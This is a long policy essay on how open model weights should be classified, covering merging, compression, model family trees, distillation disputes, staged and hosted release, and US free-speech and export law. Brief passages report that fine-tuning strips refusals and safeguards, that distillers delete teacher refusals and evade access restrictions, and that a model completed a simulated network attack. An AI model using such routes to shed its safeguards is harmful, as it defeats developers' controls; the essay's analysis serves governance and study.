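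Merging needs no training. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) defines a merged model as one that averages the parameters of several parents, whereas a fine-tuned model has a single parent. If a weight is 0.20 in a model fine-tuned for medicine and 0.30 in one fine-tuned for programming, an equal merge sets it to 0.25 and averages every other weight the same way. The parents normally need the same architecture, and merging tends to work best when they descend from the same base model, because their weights are then still close together. The study's sample of 143 models descended from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, includes both fine-tuned and merged models.

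*Darwin Family* (2026) describes models that its developers made by evolutionary merging, which tries many mixtures and builds on the better ones. It reports more than 96,000 downloads of these models by April 2026. About two thirds of the downloads were of copies that third parties had repackaged, many in compressed form.

The usual way to compress a model is to round its weights. Suppose the weights in one block lie between -0.8 and 0.7. Four bits can represent 16 values, so a program can store each weight as a whole number from -8 to 7, along with one scaling factor of 0.1 for the whole block. It stores 0.234 as 2, which the inference program reads back as 0.2. Rounding this way takes very little computing.

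Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that fine-tuning can cheaply and easily remove the refusals a developer built into a model. It can also restore knowledge that a filter kept out of training, and it can change a model in ways nobody intended. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, and standard tests often missed the change.

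### Family trees on Hugging Face

People publish modified models and then modify those, so researchers can draw family trees of models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines the root of a tree as a pretrained model and requires every other model to start from the parameters of exactly one parent. A merged model has several parents, so it does not fit. The definition also assumes that no intermediate model is missing from the record, which is often untrue of real families because people can modify a model without publishing the result.

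Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of their family trees starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned and 13 compressed. Only two of these had descendants of their own, and both were fine-tuned. People evidently made the compressed copies to use and the fine-tuned ones partly to build on. Many trees were broad and shallow, but some chains ran to nearly 40 generations. The trees include only the relationships that uploaders recorded.

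They also studied how models change from parent to child, using the models' tags and documentation rather than their weights. Models from the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other, on average, more than they resembled the parent, which suggests that people tend to make similar changes.

The original developer's terms often disappear as models are modified and republished. Among 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a child model derived from it, about 15 percent had different licenses, and the changes mostly ran from restrictive licenses to permissive ones. The license for Google's Gemma models forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include its terms. When developers of derived models replaced that license, they most often chose one of two standard software licenses without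 those conditions. Documentation also shrank by about half from parent to child. A license can be hard to enforce even when its terms stay attached. Özcan and colleagues mention the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license prohibited.

A few base models account for a large share of the descendants. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 base models and found that Alibaba's Qwen family was the basis for 1 percent of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69 percent in February 2026. The share based on Meta's Llama models peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent. These figures include only derivatives with more than five downloads and exclude copies that were merely repackaged for personal computers.

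The number of Qwen derivatives depends heavily on what one counts. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 in March, or more than 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. Constellation Research put Hugging Face's August figure at 151,448, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 that month.

Few of these models attract many users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of Hugging Face's download records, excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads. That removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4 percent of the downloads. Some derivatives are widely used, however. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' models in compressed form.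 It had 16.4 percent of downloads, compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek. Many users therefore run a version of a model that was published by someone other than its developer.

### Copying a model through its answers

Unlike these methods, distillation does not need the weights. The distiller sends many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, saves its answers, and trains another model, the student, to answer the same prompts similarly. The student can be smaller than the teacher and have a different architecture. It is often a model that can already write well, in which case distillation is fine-tuning on machine-written examples.

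A student model learns more from each of the teacher's answers when the distiller can see the probabilities behind it. Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 70 percent, another 20 percent and a third 10 percent. Someone who has the teacher's weights can train the student to match all three figures, while someone who receives only text sees the chosen word and needs many more answers to get the same information.

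The student never receives the teacher's weights or training data, and it learns little about subjects the prompts did not cover. It may also copy the form of an answer without learning to work it out. Any filters the host runs outside the teacher stay on the host's servers. The teacher's refusals carry over only if the distiller keeps them in the training examples, and a distiller who wants useful answers has reason to delete them.

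In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in violation of its terms of service. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests focused on reasoning, programming and tool use. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which would let DeepSeek train a model by rewarding the better ones.

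Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It did not publish this evidence, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. It also did not measure how much the exchanges improved the three companies' models, although it claimed that such labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American ones. If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about one five-hundredth of the 15 trillion that developers have used to train a single small model. That would be far too little to train a leading model from scratch, but plenty to improve an existing one.

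None of the three companies had responded publicly or answered journalists' requests when TechInformed reported the allegations. OpenAI made a similar complaint the same month, telling the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

On 24 July a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions on open-weight models. The signatories called distillation "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation" and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organizations had signed, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. A Hindustan Times editorial, *Don't close the doors on open-weight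 AI*, noted that OpenAI was defending a practice it had accused DeepSeek of.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate and notes that leading developers routinely use it on their own models. The signatories accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a real concern and want targeted legal and commercial measures against them. They don't say whether collecting a model's answers in breach of a company's terms of service would count as unlawful, which is the main point in dispute. This matters to the companies involved because covert distillation could lead to sanctions, according to a warning reported by TechRadar.

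Distillation is the part of the subject that best fits Bostrom's account of templates. He observed that a firm can learn from a rival by watching its methods, taking apart its products or hiring its staff, and he classed the resulting risk to the rival as an intellectual property hazard. A distiller similarly studies what a model does and builds another that behaves like it, so keeping the weights private does not fully protect a model from imitation. Bostrom also suggested that secrets about military technology might leak faster as the leader's advantage grew. Anthropic reports one incident consistent with this, in which MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

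A host can slow this down. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Once weights are public, a distiller can collect as many answers as their hardware allows, along with the model's full output probabilities, and the developer can't stop them by closing their account.

### Imitating a model and running it

The template label has two advantages for weights. It covers tendencies, which the data view handles badly, as well as facts, and it draws attention to what other people will make from a release. Someone who assessed only the file a developer published would overlook the compressed, merged and fine-tuned versions that many people use. The signatories of the July letter concede that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

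Most derivatives of a model are not imitations in Bostrom's sense. A firm that copies its rival's structure has to rebuild it with its own staff and may make mistakes, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model starts with an exact copy and edits it. Distilling a model or training a similar one from a technical paper does involve rebuilding, but neither requires the developer to release any weights. Bostrom's idea of imitation therefore fits best when the imitator doesn't have the weights.

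A larger problem is that a template does harm only when someone imitates it, whereas weights can do harm without anyone making a new model. If no competitor had copied the successful firm, its structure would have created no risk of this kind. But a person can download a model, run it unchanged and use its output for fraud. Kimi K3 completed its simulated network attack without further training, just as the most prominent Mirai botnets ran on code that their operators had not developed.

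Bostrom's formal definition is loose enough to count running a model as copying a pattern, because running it reproduces its behavior. But by that reasoning a pocket calculator is also a template, because each calculation reproduces the behavior its designer intended. The term would then no longer distinguish someone who learns from an example from someone who operates a machine.

If a developer could publish weights that nobody could modify or distill, that would remove the risk from derivatives, but a user could still run the model to write fraudulent messages or attack a computer network.

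## Whether weights are information, a tool or a category of their own

A developer can let people run a model without letting them copy it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that this works because a model is both information and a tool. As information, it is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on. As a tool, it runs on a suitable computer, and people can use it to write the conclusion of an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. Shevlane took the idea from philosophers of software, who had described code as a text that also works like a machine. He applied it to OpenAI's language models in his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2023).

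### Sharing part of a fact and part of a model

People can often share some facts and keep related ones private. In one of Shevlane's examples, a sniffer dog lets police learn whether a bag contains drugs without seeing what else is in it. An analyst can also learn how common a disease is without seeing any patient's record. This works because the sensitive facts are separate from the ones the police and the analyst need.

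The same weights can produce a fraudulent email and an honest one, and no part of the file serves only harmful uses. A developer therefore can't withhold enough of the model to prevent the harmful uses without making it unusable. Shevlane concludes that there is "no sweet spot" at which users know enough to do only good things.

Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some users couldn't generate any text, while others found substitute code online and could use the full chatbot. People who went to that trouble may have been more responsible than average, but he considered this a very imprecise way to control use.

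Information is also hard to take back, and anyone who receives it can pass it on. Shevlane discusses one apparent exception: Amazon deleted copies of *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles after discovering that it had no right to sell them. Amazon could do this only because it controlled the software on the devices, and customers could have saved the books elsewhere. A model's host can end users' access to it much more reliably.

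Shevlane applies the "no sweet spot" argument to blueprints and ordinary code as well as to models. He therefore distinguishes facts from instructions, and weights count as instructions, as blueprints do. Providers in other fields can also let people use a technology while keeping its design private. For example, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen each request without giving customers the machine.

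The argument is too strong for some subjects, such as the dual-use biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out of their training data. Shevlane discusses training a model so that it never learns a dangerous capability, but notes that users can retrain a published model to acquire it. His argument fits hacking better because attack and defense overlap heavily there.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive writing in bulk, so it published a technical paper and a much smaller version but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full-sized weights. In May it said it would release larger versions over time, so that people could study the effects of each before the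 next came out.

According to Shevlane, this staged release treated the model as information, because OpenAI could choose only which files to publish and when. Size was a crude way to separate good uses from bad ones, since the smaller versions were generally worse at everything. Watching how people used the smaller versions also gave limited warning about the larger ones, which OpenAI was holding back because people might misuse them in ways the smaller ones did not allow.

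OpenAI had to look for signs of misuse on the internet and could not withdraw a version after releasing it. The plan also relied on other research groups not publishing a similar model, though many could afford to train one.

In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through a website and an API, and kept the weights on its own servers. Users and outside developers' applications both needed approval. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It decided case by case on sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts. By March 2021 the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day, and Shevlane thought that only other AI systems could monitor that much text effectively.

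OpenAI had to weigh the good and bad uses of GPT-2 as a whole, but it could consider GPT-3 one application at a time. Its guidelines for GPT-3 covered risks it had not raised about GPT-2, including medical diagnosis and sorting people by protected characteristics. GPT-2 could probably have done many of the tasks these guidelines covered. Shevlane suspects that developers pay most attention to risks they can do something about. He acknowledges that the difference could also be because GPT-3 was more capable and OpenAI had had longer to think about the risks.

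Shevlane also draws on the writer David Collingridge's point that people usually learn what a technology does to society only when it is too late to reverse its spread. The interface eased this problem by letting OpenAI see how customers were using GPT-3 and change the rules. But OpenAI had a reason to hesitate, because banning a use it had previously allowed would disrupt the businesses that depended on it.

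The decisions were still difficult when access was controlled. One of Shevlane's interviewees described how hard it was to write terms that would let someone show GPT-3 to friends but not question it about religion on stage. Another thought it would be easy to pose as a researcher studying fake news while using the same account to produce it.

A developer can also try to keep some control over a model that runs on the user's computer. Shevlane describes methods that make a model perform well only with a secret key, or that make it fail if anyone alters its weights. If these methods worked, a person could have the file and still only be able to use it as a tool. He calls this "an uphill struggle" because the user controls the machine, but thinks developers will sometimes need such methods, for example in self-driving cars, which cannot depend on an internet connection.

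### Findings that no interface controls

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but published a paper about the model, along with papers on scaling laws, which describe how much models improve with more data, computing power and parameters. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, told Shevlane that publishing the GPT-3 paper had caused 99.9 percent of the model's damage. He compared this to a saying that the nuclear bomb's only secret was that it was possible. Bostrom also uses the knowledge that a nuclear bomb is possible as an example of an idea hazard.

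Leahy's percentage is a figure of speech, and whether his argument holds depends on the harm. Critics feared that the papers would speed up the development of AI systems as generally capable as people without doing as much for safety. For that risk, the findings plausibly mattered more than copies of GPT-3 would have. For spam or fake news, a working copy would have mattered more, because most people who produce these could not have trained a model themselves.

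Other groups built similar models. Shevlane mentions several in China, and Hugging Face cites BLOOM and Meta's OPT, both from 2022, as comparable models with published weights. The interface had therefore restricted access to one model for about two years but did not stop others from building similar ones.

This kind of advantage lasts less time as costs fall. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that language models' algorithms double in efficiency every 8.4 months. At that rate, the computing needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of about 140 over five years, even if hardware became no cheaper. The estimate's 95 percent confidence interval is 5.3 to 13 months, so the factor could be anywhere from about 25 to 2,600.

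OpenAI's staff took the concern seriously, and Shevlane heard that the company had delayed the papers. An interviewee explained that the arguments for and against publishing were abstract and hard to settle. Scaling laws might make research more rigorous, which could help safety, but they might also encourage governments to invest heavily in computing and race one another. Shevlane accepts much of the objection and compares a developer that governs only its interface to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. He still thinks the interface prevented direct misuse better than staged release had.

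The objection does not undermine his description of a model. OpenAI had published findings but kept the artifact private, and controlling the artifact could not undo the effects of the findings. A developer that decides to host its model still has to decide what to say about how it built the model.

### Weights as objects of study

Researchers had published models for years before anyone proposed treating them as dangerous. Shevlane writes that AI researchers regard their code much as biologists regard their laboratory notebooks, and that the best description of a model is the model itself. Other people can run it and check whether it performs as the paper claims. He thinks the custom of publishing models gives potentially hazardous machines a kind of "diplomatic immunity" when they leave the laboratory.

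Hugging Face, an advocate of open weights, made a practical case for them in its response to an inquiry by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. It argued that training has become so expensive that most people outside rich companies can study the resulting models only if someone shares the weights. It also argued that access through an interface makes some research less reliable, because the host can force researchers to switch versions, hide the probabilities behind an answer, or process inputs and outputs in ways that confuse the results. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, but any researcher who relies on a host could face these problems.

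Shevlane's solution is to let researchers study a model remotely. A researcher could send the developer a program to analyze the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends that universities and companies agree on standard rules for such access, but does not settle how to distribute it fairly. The developer must also cooperate, which may be least likely when a study could embarrass the company. Shevlane suggests that governments could require a minimum level of access, or that an independent body could host many developers' models and decide who may do what with them.

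The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that published weights help researchers find flaws and do safety research. NTIA agrees that experiments on open models often help researchers develop defenses, but warns that such experiments can also reveal ways to attack closed models, because open and closed models share some properties.

Making a model available does not guarantee that anyone will check it or the claims made about it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems safe and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with such a check could be as high as 28 percent.

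Hosting also concentrates power in the companies that own the models. Shevlane replies that people who download a model gain the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it. He also doubts that wide availability helps the weak. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but this has not spread the power to make arrests, and an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software on the boss. This is a fair answer to the claim that open weights make society more equal, but a weaker one for a researcher whose application the company has turned down.

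### Old categories, a mixture or a new kind

Some authors apply existing categories to models without finding them inadequate. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) applies Bostrom's definition of information hazards to language models, which may create such hazards because they can retrieve dangerous knowledge, explain it and apply it to a user's situation. The definition fits models that give advice, but it fits an agent that breaks into a network less well, because the user may receive no dangerous information.

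Navaie also keeps the idea of an information hazard and proposes a procedure for deciding when researchers may cite one as a reason to limit disclosure. The procedure applies to a research record that includes artifacts as well as written documents.

Hugging Face prefers the categories of computer security. It says the risks of open-weight models are in most cases "broadly similar to any other part of a software system" and depend on how people use them. It compares models designed for harm to malware. That comparison works for a model built for harassment but not for a general-purpose one, since malware has few legitimate uses outside research. So even those who think existing categories are enough do not agree on whether models belong with knowledge or with software.

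Shevlane treats weights as a mixture, which avoids having to choose a single category and allows for several kinds of content. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense of rules that a system represents implicitly and that affect its behavior. If this is correct, weights hold something closer to Ryle's skills than to a list of facts, and removing the facts would leave the skills behind. The paper does not discuss hazards.

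Shevlane's view of weights as a mixture of information and tool is more useful than a label that leaves the question undecided, because each half has a practical consequence. Publishing a file is irreversible, while lending a tool lets the host set conditions.

The best-known name for weights as a new kind of thing is "Software 2.0", which the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy popularized in 2017. In ordinary software, or Software 1.0, a person writes explicit instructions, while in Software 2.0 training produces the instructions and stores them as weights. *Wasted large language models* (2026) adopts the distinction in a study of how to reduce the models' environmental impact. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* also separates weights from ordinary programs, because no person chooses the weights' values.

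Software 2.0 is a kind of software, however, and no name for a hazard category specific to weights appears to be in general use. Policy writers instead list features of open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* takes five from Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, greater scope for customization, the ability to adapt and run a model locally, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and the developer's inability to monitor its use. The newsletter EHO Musings more bluntly describes open-weight models as having "infinite modifiability, zero observability and zero revocability".

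These features mostly come from publishing the weights, since the same file kept on a host's servers has almost none of them. EHO Musings also cites a claim by OpenAI that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If so, identical weights can be far more dangerous in one system than in another, which makes it hard to attribute the hazard to the file alone.

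### Five items compared

A new category would be useful if weights had properties that other hazardous publications lack. The table compares weights with four other items: a fact (such as the location of a secret facility), a blueprint, a program that exploits one software flaw, and a gun file, which a 3D printer can use to make parts of a weapon.

| Property | Fact | Blueprint | Exploit program | Gun file | Weights |
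|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs understanding | Yes | Yes | Little, if the program is finished | Some, to print and assemble the parts | Little to run; more if the output is advice |
| General in use | Rarely | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can be questioned | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can be modified | No; changing it makes a different claim | Yes, by a skilled designer | Yes, by a programmer | Yes, by a skilled designer | Yes, by training on examples |
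| Can be tested beforehand | Its truth, yes; its effects, hardly | Yes, by building the object | Yes, on a computer with the flaw | Yes, by printing the gun | Only in part |
| Can be recalled | No | No | No, but a patch can make it useless | No | No |

Two of the six properties are not unique to weights. None of the five items can be recalled after publication, and people can use finished exploit programs, like weights, with little understanding of them. If a program can be an information hazard, then users' lack of understanding is no reason to exclude weights.

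A model's generality makes a bigger difference. Someone deciding whether to publish an exploit program can name the flaw, list the affected products and check whether a patch is available, but nobody can do the same for a general-purpose model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can also be difficult to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones once the weights are public.

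Beginners can make use of a model's generality because they can ask it questions. Someone who misunderstands a step in a blueprint has to find help elsewhere, whereas a model's user can describe the problem and ask again. The answer may be wrong, as it was for many of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial. Neither generality nor answering questions is wholly new to software. A programming language serves many purposes but requires its user to know how to program, and people can type questions into a search engine, but it returns documents that other people wrote. Weights combine generality with the ability to answer questions in a file that a stranger can copy.

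People can modify every item in the table except the fact, but doing so requires some knowledge of how the item works. Customizing a model takes much less technical knowledge and computing power than training one, according to NTIA, and the difference will probably grow.

Model weights are harder to test than a gun file, which has one product that a tester can print and fire. A tester can only sample a model's answers, and the sample may be a poor guide to what the model will do after other people have retrained it or connected it to new tools. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap that opens when improvements after release take a model well beyond what its first safety evaluations showed.

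Developers can narrow the gap by modifying a model themselves before publishing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Other open-weight models of the time did about as well, but OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release could add new biological risks. Testing a modified model gives a better estimate of what others could do soon after release, but it cannot include methods that nobody has invented yet.

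The row on recall also omits some differences. A website can remove a model, and Hugging Face argues that this greatly reduces its availability, although removal doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded or share directly with one another. Exploit programs become less useful as people install patches. No comparable repair works against a model that can attempt many kinds of task, though defenders can still fix particular weaknesses that it exploits.

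*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that developers train a large model on many machines at once and save numerous copies of its weights along the way. Even if the weights were never published, a developer that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to a foreign government. The same would be true of any secret file that its owner had copied widely, including a blueprint.

The comparison favors treating weights as a mixture of information and tool. Weights are as permanent as any published file and as easy to use as a finished program, so existing hazard categories already cover much of the risk. But those categories don't describe a publication whose uses its publisher cannot list. A new name would mark that difference, but developers would still not know which uses to worry about or how likely they are.

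## How United States law has classified code and weights

United States law treats information and tools differently. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, so a publisher has stronger protection if a file counts as speech than if it counts as a device. Export rules control what people may send abroad but exempt information that is already public. Judges have applied free-speech law to encryption programs, DVD software and files for printing guns. Regulators put some model weights on the export control list in 2025, and in June 2026 the government went further and restricted foreigners' use of two models whose weights the public could not download.

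### Source code as expression

In the 1990s, US export rules required a license to publish certain encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Two professors who wanted to publish their own programs challenged the rules. Programmers write **source code** in a language people can read, such as Python, and other software translates it into **object code**, a machine language meant for computers. Krause (2026) discussed both professors' cases in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a federal appeals court (Third Circuit) decision in a dispute over gun files.

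Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression. The majority reasoned that people can read source code, and that cryptographers were using it to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. It took no position on object code because it had no evidence that anyone used object code to express anything. Judge Bright agreed with the result but pointed out that source code also controls computers, and thought the First Amendment did not protect it in that role. Judge Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code a "building tool", even if academics share it to show what they have built. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, which became moot before the rehearing. The opinion is not binding, but lawyers still cite it.

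The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a professor wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can use it to exchange ideas about programming. It did not ask whether anyone had actually used the code this way. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

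The Sixth Circuit left open whether the professor could publish freely and sent the case back for a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, the government may restrict speech for an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, as long as the rule does not burden much more speech than necessary. Krause explains the ruling using the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's distinction between coverage and protection. Free-speech law covers an activity if a court must examine restrictions on it, and protects the activity only if the restrictions fail that examination.

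### Messages meant for a machine

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered who receives a program's message and whether the message works through the recipient's mind. The program told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and its sellers wanted customers to follow the signals mechanically. The court reasoned that commands that trigger a machine are communication but not speech in the First Amendment's sense, and that signals a person follows without thinking are much the same.

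The same court built on this in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). The defendant had posted the source code and object code of a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. A federal copyright law bans trafficking in such programs, and he argued that the ban violated his right to free speech. The court distinguished three kinds of recipient:

- The First Amendment never protects what a programmer communicates to **a computer**.
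- It may protect what a programmer communicates to **the program's user**, depending partly on whether the message engages the user's mind or will. A momentary action, such as a click that starts the program, does not turn the program's function into speech.
- It covers what a programmer communicates to **another programmer**, in source code or object code, because people with the right training can understand both.

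The court treated the DVD program as partly speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It still upheld the ban, because the ban targeted only the program's capacity to make a computer unlock a DVD, which the court did not regard as speech.

The Second Circuit's question about the recipient's mind is close to asking whether someone must understand the information before it can cause harm. Someone who uses the DVD program learns nothing about encryption, while a programmer who reads the same file may learn how the encryption works. The court could uphold the ban without denying that the file communicates something, because it considered what each recipient does with the file.

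Courts have occasionally treated printed documents as tools too. Krause cites *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which the Ninth Circuit described a book about mushrooms as pure thought and expression but compared an aeronautical chart to a compass. Pilots use a chart as an instrument and rely on its accuracy. The distinction is not entirely clear, since people also rely on a mushroom guide when deciding what to eat.

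### Gun files in the Third Circuit

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered it to stop publishing them for the state's residents. That November the state made it a crime to give unlicensed people in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or gun part. By then the company had stopped offering downloads and was mailing the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards. It resumed publishing the files online in 2020 but screens out people outside the United States and New Jersey residents without a federal firearms license.

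The company's collection includes computer-aided manufacturing files, which are ready to put into a printer, and computer-aided design files, which hold a digital model of an object and, according to the company, are not ready for printing. It also includes plain text files about how to assemble a gun or about firearms law. In its complaint the company called the files "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves. It argued that all code is speech and that its files would count as protected expression under any test.

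The Third Circuit ruled on 12 February 2026 that not all code is speech. Judge Krause agreed with the other appeals courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Anyone who claims its protection must show that the restriction burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. Krause also rejected the comparison of code to a musical score, because a score has no purely functional use.

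Krause used an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr to show that a capacity to communicate is not enough for First Amendment protection. Kerr observed that robbing a bank is a very effective way to teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a First Amendment right to rob banks. Similarly, laws against distributing computer viruses and ransomware do not automatically violate coders' freedom of expression.

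The company also relied on two Supreme Court cases to argue that information itself is speech. *Bartnicki v. Vopper* concerned a recording of a private phone call about a teachers' union's negotiating strategy. Krause replied that the Court had based its analysis on the purpose of passing on the recording, and that a conversation on a public issue was already at the core of protected speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the Court struck down a restriction on selling data about doctors' prescriptions, but mainly because the state wanted to suppress marketing messages it disliked.

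Under the Third Circuit's test, a court must consider the code's technical nature and purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code communicates, if anything. Krause never applied the test to the gun files because the company's complaint gave too little information. The complaint did not explain which files the New Jersey law covered, and the law would not affect a text about firearms legislation or a history of the pistol. The complaint described the files as important technical, scientific, artistic and political expression but gave no supporting facts. The company had declined the lower court's invitation to add details. The Third Circuit therefore upheld the dismissal, which prevents the company from bringing the same claims again, without deciding whether a printable gun file is speech.

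On 10 August the company asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed a brief opposing review on 25 November. The request suggests that at least one justice was interested, but the Court often turns down such cases. At the beginning of December, the docket listed no decision on the petition.

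### Whether weights would count as speech

None of these cases involved model weights, and both sides of a future case could find support in them. The table applies the Third Circuit's considerations to a developer that publishes weights.

| Consideration | Argument that weights are speech | Argument that they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Researchers can study weights, and object code can count as speech | Nobody can read the numbers as they would read source code |
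| How people use the file | Researchers use it to check published claims | Most recipients run the model without examining the file |
| Who communicates with whom | A developer shares its results with other developers | The file directs a computer |
| Purpose | To contribute to research | To perform tasks for users |
| What it communicates | The exact outcome of a training method | Nothing that anyone chose to say through the numbers |

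The case for treating weights as speech is strongest when one researcher sends them to another. This resembles the exchange among cryptographers in *Bernstein* and fits Shevlane's observation that AI researchers regard the model itself as its best description. *Corley* also supports this case because it extended First Amendment coverage to object code, which is hard to read. But a trained programmer can work out what each instruction in object code does, whereas researchers can explain only parts of what a large model's weights do.

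Model outputs complicate the comparison with a machine. A chatbot's answer works through the mind of the user who reads it, whereas the DVD program gave its user an unlocked film. An agent that breaks into a network is closer to the DVD program, because the person who starts it may read nothing. The same weights can power both a chatbot and an agent, so the Third Circuit's context-dependent test could cover a file in one setting and not in another. The test gives less guidance on a public download, which serves researchers, businesses and criminals at the same time.

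Source code for training or running a model has a better claim to be speech than the weights do, because programmers write it in a form that others can read, and a technical paper has the best claim. A government might therefore find it easier to restrict the weights than the papers that Connor Leahy blamed for most of GPT-3's effects.

Even if weights counted as speech, a government could restrict them because of what they do, as the Second Circuit allowed for the DVD program. But a ban on a general-purpose model would be harder to justify. The DVD program had one function, so the ban burdened little else. A ban on publishing weights would also stop people from using them to write, translate or do research. Under intermediate scrutiny, a court would have to decide whether the ban restricts much more than the government's purpose requires.

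### The exemption for published software

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what people may send out of the United States and which foreigners may receive it. The regulations apply to goods, software and technology, which includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

Software that has already spread widely is exempt from export controls. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this exemption to one in US sanctions law for "informational materials", and explains that both protect free access to information. Sending controlled model weights to one company abroad may require a license, while publishing the same weights for everyone takes them outside the rules. The exemption is also practical, since a license requirement cannot keep a public file from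 people who have already downloaded it.

The rules also distinguish between source code and object code. When someone in the United States gives a foreign national technology or source code, the rules treat this as an export to that person's home country, called a **deemed export**. Giving the same person object code is not a deemed export, although sending object code abroad can still be an export. According to the Harvard Law Review, people can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the work is difficult and inefficient.

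The export rules and free-speech law therefore reach nearly opposite results for source code because people can understand it. Judges have been most willing to treat it as speech for that reason, while BIS has been most concerned about it because a foreigner who understands how a program works can build on it. Neither distinction was designed for weights, which nobody can read but which recipients can retrain. A company in the United States could give weights to a foreign employee without a deemed export if they counted as object code, but it might need a license if they counted as technology.

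### The 2025 rule on weights

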